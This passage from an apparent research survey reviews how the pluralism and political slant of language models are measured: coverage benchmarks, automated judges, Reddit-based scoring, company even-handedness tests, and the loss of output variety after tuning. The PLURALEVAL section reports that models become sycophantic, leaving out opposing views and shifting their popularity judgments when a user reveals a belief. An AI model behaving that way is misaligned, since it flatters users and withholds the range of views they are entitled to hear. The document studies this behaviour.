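There is better evidence that the ranking depends on the questions. O4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the PRISM ones, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on PRISM. Both DeepSeek V3's lead on PRISM (p = 0.005) and o4-mini's lead on the weighted political score (0.540, p = 0.0001) pass the stricter test. O4-mini also came first in an earlier workshop version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and used the 30 political questions. A model's political score would therefore not help much in choosing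 a model for discussions of family life or religion.

### Coverage and perceived political slant

The political questions come from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), in which 10,007 Americans compared pairs of responses from 24 models on 30 topics and judged their political slant. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants judged Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

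Among the seven models that appear in both studies, those with higher coverage on the 15 shared questions tended to look more slanted. The correlation was −0.41, which is negative because models that favor Democrats have slant scores below zero. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call this a potential tradeoff between neutrality and pluralism.

Seven models are far too few to establish a tradeoff. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong tradeoff, no relationship, or a moderate relationship in the other direction. The rank correlation is weaker still, at −0.32. A later paper, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), nevertheless cites the result as "proving" that pluralism is more than giving safe, centrist answers. That conclusion is sound, but it follows from the definitions and from cases like the carbon question, where a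 moderate response represented three people, rather than from this correlation.

If the relationship is real, it may be partly because a model can gain coverage by taking a side. O4-mini covered the largest group on carbon emissions with an argument for strict rules, which opponents of regulation would probably call slanted. A better test of whether neutrality reduces coverage would have people rate how well a single model's responses represent them, with and without an instruction to be neutral. Westwood and colleagues found that asking models to be neutral produced more ambivalent responses, which people saw as more neutral.

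### Using a model to predict the ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. This automated judge predicts each rating from the participant's written view and their ratings of the seven other responses to the same question. The researchers tested it only on the 15 political questions because of the cost, so its accuracy on the PRISM questions, which make up three-quarters of the benchmark, is unknown.

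The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so most of the accuracy may come from knowing how that person rates responses in general. The judge needs those ratings, so it can score a new model on the existing questions, but a new question or another country would require a new human study.

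The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human scores. To calculate it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven, then repeated this for each model. Most of the data on the two sides of each comparison were therefore identical. Comparing the eight models' predicted scores directly with their human scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.26, mainly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

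Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down candidate models before a human study. Its top four included three of the four models that people rated highest, and its top six included five of people's top six. The second result is only slightly better than chance, since choosing six of the eight models at random would get 4.5 right on average.

The researchers used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 from xAI scored 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. The judge's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high, so the difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to interpret. The project page by Poole-Dayan and colleagues lists only eight assessed models.

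Gemini 3 Pro's low score contrasts with a Washington Post test of a later version. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both political perspectives in 93% of cases, while GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. The two results may not conflict, since the models and methods differ, but they raise the possibility that responses presenting both sides get low coverage scores because neither side feels represented.

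### Feeling represented and being represented

The automated judge is instructed to assess whether the whole response represents one person's view. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, object that this often favors a response that takes a side over one that sets out several views. They rewrote the instructions so that a response earns a high rating if it contains a clear and prominent perspective matching the person's view. They acknowledge that this is a different measure, of whether a view is included, and do not offer it as a direct replacement.

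The same problem may affect human raters. A supporter of gun rights might give a response a 2 even though it states their argument accurately, because the next paragraph argues for stricter laws. Another person might give a vague response a 4 because its tone is agreeable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging for future research. Their example of a perfectly pluralistic response is hypothetical, and no participants rated one. Some of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may therefore come from people who would rate any response that presents several views below 4.

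With the new instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on all 60 questions, 0.462 on the PRISM ones and 0.376 on the political ones. These scores are not comparable with the human-rated ones because both the rater and the rule are different. GPT-5.4 scored this low even though Fu and colleagues had asked it for multiple perspectives and the judge did not penalize it for giving them. This may be partly because they asked for historical, technical, economic and similar viewpoints, and a response can discuss all of these without stating the positions of people who disagree. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, scored 0.337 with the same request and 0.428 after Fu and colleagues trained it to cover more perspectives.

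Neither version of the score directly penalizes a response for including unreasonable views, although Sorensen and colleagues' definition excludes them. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should report coverage together with validity, the share of a response's views that belong to the reference set. If the reference set contains four views and a response presents six, three of which match, its coverage is 0.75 and its validity is 0.5. Adding more views from outside the set would lower validity and leave coverage unchanged, unless the additions led raters to score the response lower.

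The set of viewpoints has no such filter either, because every group of participants counts, regardless of the evidence for its view. This matters little for a question about what makes a good friend, but it matters more for a PRISM question that asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true. If a participant names a false theory and ends up in a group of one, a response will probably lose coverage for correctly rejecting that theory.

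## Scoring the range of views in free text

A cheaper alternative to the human ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected is to take what people have already written, such as comments in an online discussion, and use a language model to check which of their views appear in a response.

The procedure usually has four steps. Researchers collect many human texts on one question. They split each text into separate claims, since a single comment may make several points. They then merge claims that mean the same thing to get a list of distinct views, called the reference set. Finally, a language model judges which of these views the response expresses.

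### Coverage and validity

Let R be the reference set and V the set of views in the response. Coverage and validity are then:

Coverage = |{r ∈ R : some v ∈ V matches r}| / |R|

Validity = |{v ∈ V : some r ∈ R matches v}| / |V|

Researchers who study search engines call these recall and precision. They often combine the two into an F1 score, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × coverage × validity / (coverage + validity)

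Suppose residents' comments on the car-free streets contain five views: the streets would be safer, the air would be cleaner, disabled people need exemptions, shops would lose customers, and traffic would move to nearby roads. The table compares three answers. No two matching points in the same answer express the same view.

| Answer | Points made | Points that match | Coverage | Validity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
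| Short | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Longer | 8 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Longest | 10 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The longer answer has twice the coverage of the short one but half the validity. The longest answer adds two points that nobody in the discussion made, but it has the same coverage as the longer answer, so coverage alone cannot distinguish them.

A sensible point lowers an answer's validity if it has no match in the reference set. For example, validity falls if an answer mentions that fire engines need access and no resident thought of this. Low validity can therefore mean that the answer contains odd claims or that the reference set is incomplete.

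### Reddit discussions as a reference set

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, by Mundada, Surana and colleagues, applies this procedure to WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads come from AskEconomics, AskPolitics and AITA, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The scoring method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarizes each group as one view.

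The researchers asked each model to list in one response a fixed number of opinions, such as ten, that people might have about a situation. This imitates a request from a user who wants to know what others think. It tests how many views a model can list on request, but an ordinary answer to the same question might include far fewer. The fixed number also limits the scores. If each opinion matches at most one view, a list of ten can cover no more than half the views in a thread that has twenty.

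Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing views. This tendency to agree with the user is known as sycophancy. The test used only threads with many contradictory views, so the result applies to divided discussions.

The user's belief also affected the models' judgments of what other people think. In another test, the researchers showed a model two views from a thread and asked which was more popular. They measured popularity by adding up the votes for the comments that expressed each view. In one version, which used AITA threads and pairs of views at least ten votes apart, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. Guessing would give 50%. The drop is modest, but the user's belief has no bearing on which view is more popular on Reddit, so it should not have changed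 the answers.

The vote totals are only a rough guide to popularity. When a comment expresses two opinions, all its votes count toward both, even if readers liked only one.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why a test of a model's overall answers could miss this problem. Suppose half of a city's residents support car-free streets and half oppose them, and a model agrees with everyone who states a view. The model's answers overall split evenly, as the residents do, but nobody who states a view hears any disagreement. A test for this has to compare answers to the same question with and without a stated belief, as PLURALEVAL does.

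All these scores depend on who wrote the comments. An answer could cover everything Reddit users said about a tax and still omit the main concern of retired people, who may rarely post there. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and differ ideologically from the general population. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit, and noted that the method would work with other sources. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its data collection method captures. They ask researchers to record who judged each view reasonable.

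### How well models tell views apart

The procedure relies on models to recognize when two passages express the same view. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short arguments on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a debate website that sorts arguments into pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each argument, each about 100 words long, in the style of related Reddit comments. This gave 3,810 texts, each with a known source argument.

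The benchmark has three tasks, each with 500 examples. The first is to count the distinct opinions in a passage that combines several texts, some of which express the same opinion. The second is to pick the argument that a single text came from. The third is to decide whether a mixed passage is mostly for or against the topic. The table compares people with the best of 12 models on each measure. The models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

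| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting: exactly right | 44.0% | 36.2% (QwQ-32B) |
| Counting: average error | 1.01 | 0.94 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Matching: right argument | 90.6% | 85.4% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) |
| Matching: right side of the debate | 94.3% | 95.0% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) |
| Overall lean of a passage | 85.6% | 76.4% (GPT-4o) |

People beat every model by a clear margin on exact counts, matching the right argument and judging the overall lean, but the best models were slightly ahead of people on the other two measures. Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin, which is true only of the first three measures.

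People's low score on counting matters more for free-text benchmarks than the models' scores do. If people agree with the official count only 44% of the time, the number of distinct views in a discussion is partly a matter of judgment. The official count followed Kialo's division of each debate into arguments. GPT-4o's versions also added details, so some passages may have contained more ideas than the official count included.

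When models were wrong, they usually counted too many opinions. On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low, and the rest were unusable. In one passage, eight texts expressed four opinions, and four of the eight made the same argument that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity.

Splitting views in this way would distort a coverage score. Suppose a model building the reference set for the street plan lists safety three times, as "fewer crashes", "safer for children" and "less danger to cyclists". The set grows from five views to seven. An answer that only discusses safety in general might match three of the seven, raising its coverage from 0.20 to 0.43. An answer that covers the four other views drops from 0.80 to 0.57.

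Mundada and colleagues checked their own grouping by having people compare it with one from another method based on language models. People preferred the new grouping 65.5% of the time. This supports the choice of method, but a preferred grouping can still contain duplicates.

### Lenient judges and long answers

Judging whether a response expresses a view is another source of error. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of PLURALEVAL's judgments, balanced between matches and non-matches, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had counted two opinions as a match when they were on the same topic but differed subtly. If half of the 100 pairs were matches according to the judge, people rejected between a fifth and two-fifths of those matches. The judge's coverage scores are therefore probably too high.

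The researchers argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge was lenient with all of them. This is reasonable if the models write in similar ways. But a lenient judge could raise scores more for models that make broad statements, which relate to many views without expressing any of them precisely.

A lenient judge can also favor longer answers. Suppose the judge compares each missing view with every point in the answer and independently makes a false match 5% of the time. A missing view then has a 14% chance of counting as covered if the answer makes three points, and a 40% chance if it makes ten. Longer answers can therefore gain coverage from false matches as well as from including more views. Reporting validity only partly solves the problem, because false matches raise validity too. Asking every model for the same number of opinions, as PLURALEVAL does, is a better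 safeguard.

A reviewer asked for evidence that people regard answers with higher PLURALEVAL scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be hard to test because each rater would need to know all the views in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking people only about their own views, though this requires recruiting people who hold each view.

### Comparing sets of texts

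The methods described so far score one response at a time. Researchers can also collect many responses to the same prompt and compare their range with that of many human texts. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does this for book reviews. It identifies the aspects of a book that reviewers discuss and treats combinations of aspects as perspectives. The models' reviews were less varied than people's, but asking a model to write as a particular kind of person narrowed the gap.

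Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid splitting texts into claims altogether. A separate program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers and lie close together. If H is the set of human texts, M the set of model texts and d the distance from a text to the nearest member of a set, the two scores are:

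Coverage = |{h ∈ H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

In-boundary rate = |{m ∈ M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|

These correspond to coverage and validity, but use closeness instead of the judge's decision. The researchers set the maximum distance ε to the median distance between a human text and its 15th-nearest human neighbor.

Their example uses ideas for what to do with a rope. People suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model comes close to three of the four human ideas, so its coverage is 0.75, and two of its three ideas are close to a human one, so its in-boundary rate is 0.67. The method does not merge duplicates, so both human ideas about cattle count, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones. Merging them would lower coverage to 0.67.

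Yang and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three creative tasks. The models suggested uses for a rope, listed ten unrelated words, and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. The researchers also scored a second sample of human texts, the same size as each model's sample, to see how well one set of human texts covers another. The table gives the averages at two temperatures.

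| Task | Measure | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1 | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | Coverage | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 |
| Uses for a rope | In-boundary rate | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Unrelated words | Coverage | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 |
| Unrelated words | In-boundary rate | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | Coverage | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 |
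| Fan fiction | In-boundary rate | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

The models' output covered much less of the human texts than other people's writing did, and the gap was widest for unusual texts. Raising the temperature increased coverage but moved more of the output outside the human range. When the output of several models was combined, each added model increased coverage by less, and the combined set still covered less than one human sample.

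The human in-boundary rates show that a validity score of 1 is a poor target. About one in ten texts in the second human sample fell outside the range of the first because people have unusual ideas. The models had higher in-boundary rates partly because they rarely expressed uncommon ideas.

The size of the gap depends on ε. For the rope task, the models' average coverage was 21% of the human sample's at a smaller ε, 40% at the main setting and 60% at a larger one. Texts that count as close can also differ considerably. In an audit of the fan fiction by people and language models, only 32% of the covered pairs had clearly similar events, compared with 11% of the uncovered pairs and 42% of the closest pairs of human texts. Some of the difference between human and model stories may arise because the models wrote complete short stories in response to a prompt, while the human texts came from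 a fan fiction site.

Yang and colleagues describe their framework as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it does not measure how often a model gives each kind of answer. A human text counts as covered if a single model text is close to it, so a model could write the same story 99% of the time and still cover nearly everything if its remaining stories were varied enough. The framework has also not yet been shown to work for opinions. An embedding might place two comments on car-free streets close together because they use similar words, even if they take opposite sides. Yang and colleagues suggest applying the method to free-text survey answers in future.

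### Which topics disappear

A coverage score does not identify the missing views. To study "generative monoculture", the tendency of models to produce less varied text than their training data, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, therefore measured how often models mention particular topics. They compared the models' output with that of base models instead of human texts to isolate the effect of post-training.

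The researchers asked open models from eight families for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers per wording from each model. They used GPT-5-mini to extract keywords from the answers, and it found 94% of the keywords that a person had marked in a sample. They then sorted the keywords into 48 topics with 89% accuracy.

Post-training made renewable energy much more common in the answers and nuclear energy, political and social approaches, and alternative economic systems less common. For large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but odds differ from probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%, roughly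 eight times as often.

The pattern varied across groups of models. Small, fast models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the post-trained models from the eight open families, and mentioned political and economic change even less often. Asking these models to brainstorm first made their answers more varied but brought back only some of the lost topics. On homelessness and poverty, post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning universal basic income by about 27 and cut the odds of mentioning landlord reform by about 95%.

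The prompts probably made the narrowing look stronger than it would in longer answers. Many limited the answer to one sentence giving the best or most promising "concrete" solution, which leaves little room for a second topic and may favor technology over political change. The study is good evidence about which solution a model puts first, but not about what it would include in several paragraphs. The study also has no human reference set, so it cannot show whether the base models' mix of topics was closer to the views of the public or climate experts.

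### Company tests of political even-handedness

AI companies run related tests for political bias in their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example to argue for the Republican and then the Democratic approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused.

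| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The first two criteria measure different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness but was not among the four models that most often acknowledged the other side. It could get this result by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each side, which is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism. The comparison between companies is imperfect because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

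A text can acknowledge an opposing view without covering it. Anthropic's grader checked for caveats and words such as "however" and "although", as well as direct statements of opposing views. An essay in favor of car-free streets might include the sentence "Although some residents object, the benefits are clear." That acknowledges opposition without describing any objection, such as lost customers or displaced traffic. Each pair of prompts also has only two sides, so the test can't detect when both answers omit a third position, such as allowing exemptions.

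A higher rate of acknowledgment is not always better, either. Many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a one-sided argument, and a user who wants practice material for a debate may not want the other side included.

Graders can disagree about vague answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the Claude grader with GPT-5. Some of their disagreements involved pairs of answers that called an issue complex and noted that people have different perspectives, without giving details. Claude graded these pairs as lacking even-handedness, apparently because it gave more weight to substance. The two graders agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but they could still make the same errors.

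OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring coverage. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers for five kinds of bias. One is "asymmetric coverage", which means emphasizing one perspective or leaving others out when several are legitimate and the user has not asked for a one-sided answer, such as a persuasive essay.

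The test has no list of views that people hold, however, so the grader has to decide which perspectives are legitimate and whether any are missing. If the grader and the tested model overlook the same view, the omission doesn't affect the score. The overall score also combines asymmetric coverage with other problems, such as stating personal opinions and dismissing the user's view. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

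OpenAI found little bias when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when they were emotionally charged, especially when the charged prompts were liberal. Like the PLURALEVAL results, this suggests that a test using only neutral questions will overestimate how balanced a model is with users who reveal their views. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It attributes this partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, so the estimate does not measure how often answers to such questions are biased.

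## Released models before and after preference training

Developers of open models often release both the base model and the assistant they made from it. Researchers can ask the two versions the same questions and see which comes closer to people's answers. In OpinionQA, for example, the tuned text-davinci-003 matched people's answers less closely than the base model davinci. Later comparisons cover more models, with mixed results.

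### Survey answers before and after tuning

Sorensen and colleagues compared six pairs of models on GlobalOpinionQA, using answers from people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and on a 120-question personality inventory, using answers from a global sample. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's before and after tuning, averaged over five prompts.

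| Base model and tuned version | US | Japan | Germany | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
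| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance rose in every comparison but one of the 24, GPT-3 on the personality inventory, and the tuned models' answers also had lower entropy. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 pair because OpenAI no longer offered the original models and the researchers could not confirm that davinci-002 is the base of gpt-3.5-turbo.

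The base models' answers were not close to people's either. On these questions, every base model was further from each of the three countries than Americans and Japanese are from each other (0.26). Gemma's base model was about equally far from all three countries, which would be expected if its answers contained little information about any of them. The table has no score for random answers, so it does not show how much of the base models' advantage came from spreading their answers evenly.

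The table also does not isolate the effect of preference training. Sorensen and colleagues list Alpaca and Tulu as RLHF models, but their developers trained the original LLaMA versions only on example answers. Tulu's distance from US answers still rose by 0.14, nearly as much as Gemma's, so training on example answers alone can have a large effect.

### Questions that divide people and questions that don't

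Tuning can also bring a model closer to people, depending on the question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The datasets include OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and personality tests. If P is the people's distribution, Q the model's and U a uniform distribution, the score is:

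S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, and random answers score 0. The denominator is averaged over the dataset to avoid dividing by zero when people are evenly split.

Of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 (32B), scored 15.9, and ten models scored below 0. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss when the entropy of people's answers exceeded about 80% of its maximum. If this pattern holds, tuning would make a model worse at predicting the 50/30/20 split on the car-free streets, which has 94% of the maximum entropy, and better at predicting opinion in a city split 90/5/5, which has 36%.

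The scoring rule explains part of the pattern. Across the general-population questions, the average distance between people's answers and a uniform distribution is 0.335. If a dataset had that average, a model answering at random would score about 50 on the 50/30/20 question and −69 on the 90/5/5 one. A base model with nearly even answers would therefore outscore its tuned version on divided questions, even if its answers didn't reflect who holds which view.

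Hu and colleagues also used a different method for each kind of model. They read base models' letter probabilities but asked tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did much worse with letter probabilities and often scored below 0. This shows each kind of model at its best, but the difference between their scores reflects the method as well as the training.

The same problem affects the researchers' explanation of the result. Their statistical analysis splits the effect of tuning into a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers and a gain of 6.46 points from everything else. They attribute the gain mainly to better instruction following. But every tuned model stated percentages and no base model did, so the gain also includes any effect of this difference in method.

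The full results include intermediate versions of OLMo 2, which allow a cleaner comparison. The model's developers trained it first on examples and then with DPO, a form of preference training.

| OLMo 2 size | Base | After examples | After DPO | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

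The drop after training on examples coincides with the change in how the researchers asked the questions, but they asked all the later versions in the same way. Preference training lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points and raised the other two models' scores by 30 and 9 points. These figures do not support a general rule that preference training makes a model worse at predicting people's answers.

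### Asking both versions in the same way

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models before and after preference training, using both methods and 59 questions from a Pew survey about the economy. In one task, the model answered in free text as an interviewee, and another language model assigned each reply to a survey option. In the other, the model stated the percentages directly. The table gives the total variation distance between the models' distributions and people's answers, averaged over the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For a uniform distribution, the distance was 0.271.

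| Model | Base, as interviewees | Tuned, as interviewees | Base, stating percentages | Tuned, stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning made all three models much worse at producing a realistic set of interviews but made two of them better at describing public opinion. (The tuned 32B model belongs to the slightly later Olmo 3.1 release.) The tuned models' interviews were too alike, even though the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Tuning's different effects on the two tasks help explain why studies disagree about it, since some ask models to play respondents and others ask them for percentages.

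The base models' interviews were barely better than random answers when measured by total variation, beating the uniform distribution in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 when measured by Wasserstein distance, which counts an answer near the right option as a smaller error than one far from it.

The differences between groups are better evidence that the base models were not answering at random. Their answers differed systematically between Democrats and Republicans, which random answers would not do. The pairs of groups that differed most in the survey also tended to differ most in the base models' simulations, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, and the simulated differences were about 70% as large as the real ones. The tuned models matched the pattern less well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.59, and exaggerated the differences about twofold.

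*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of behavior, also favors base models. It collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did next. Almost every base model in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than its tuned version. The base models' average advantage was small, at 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models and 0.14 over reasoning models. But across four generations of Qwen, the advantage grew from 0.02 to 0.16, while the base models kept improving.

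Overconfidence alone would worsen this score, because a model that gives almost all its probability to one action does badly whenever someone does something else. But it would not change which action the model gives the highest probability, and Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were also worse at identifying the most likely action. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word, have little to do with opinion, so the study is only indirect evidence about pluralism.

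Further training can make a model better at predicting people's behavior. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, did this better than its base model, including on new tasks.

### Which stage of training reduces variety

Most developers release only a model's first and last versions. Olmo 3's developers also released intermediate versions, which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to track how varied the model's answers were through training. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to PRISM's questions about values, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by comparing their embeddings.

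Olmo's developers built two assistants in the same three stages but with different data. The Think model learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model as it was after the first stage, then learned from a broader mix of examples. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped the examples and DPO and used only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

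| Version | Examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both assistants, learning from examples removed more variety than DPO did. DPO had a larger effect on Instruct than on Think, perhaps because Think had little variety left. The broader examples restored some of the variety that the narrow ones had removed, but the two assistants ended up with nearly the same amount of variety. Making the Think model answer without reasoning did not restore its variety.

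RL-Zero kept its variety, but its output was lower in quality. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The reinforcement learning in all three lines rewarded mostly checkable results, such as correct answers, so the last column of changes is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF.

The loss was especially large on questions about values. On PRISM, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, according to a separate program that checks whether one statement follows from another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was just inconsistent. They also note that their measures show whether the range of answers narrowed, but not which perspectives were lost.

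### Similarity between different companies' models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different companies' models have become alike, which would limit the range of views people can find by using several assistants. Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests were based on what users had asked a chatbot. On a scale where 1 means identical embeddings, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared whole phrases. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

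Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It was typically 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range between companies is therefore about what one would expect even if the models expressed different ideas.

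Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the original study's models mentioned a river in 90% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has human answers to compare against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online and gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

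These results provide little evidence about the effect of preference training, because they include no comparison with the models' base versions. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes, but leave the question open. The results also provide little evidence about opinion, since most of the requests were for creative or practical writing. On contested questions, the eight assistants in OvertonBench together covered many more viewpoints than any one of them did, so they did not all cover the same ones.

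### Whether anything valuable is lost

A fall in variety would matter less if each of the assistant's answers included the views that the base model spreads across several. Lake and colleagues interpret their comparison of Llama 2 (7B) with its chat version this way. Suppose a base model answers the street question five times: two answers support broad expansion, one wants exemptions, one wants to keep access as it is, and one is a stray block of computer data. The assistant gives all three positions every time and leaves out the data. Its answers hardly vary, but someone who asks only once sees all three positions. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the assistant has less distributional pluralism but more Overton pluralism.

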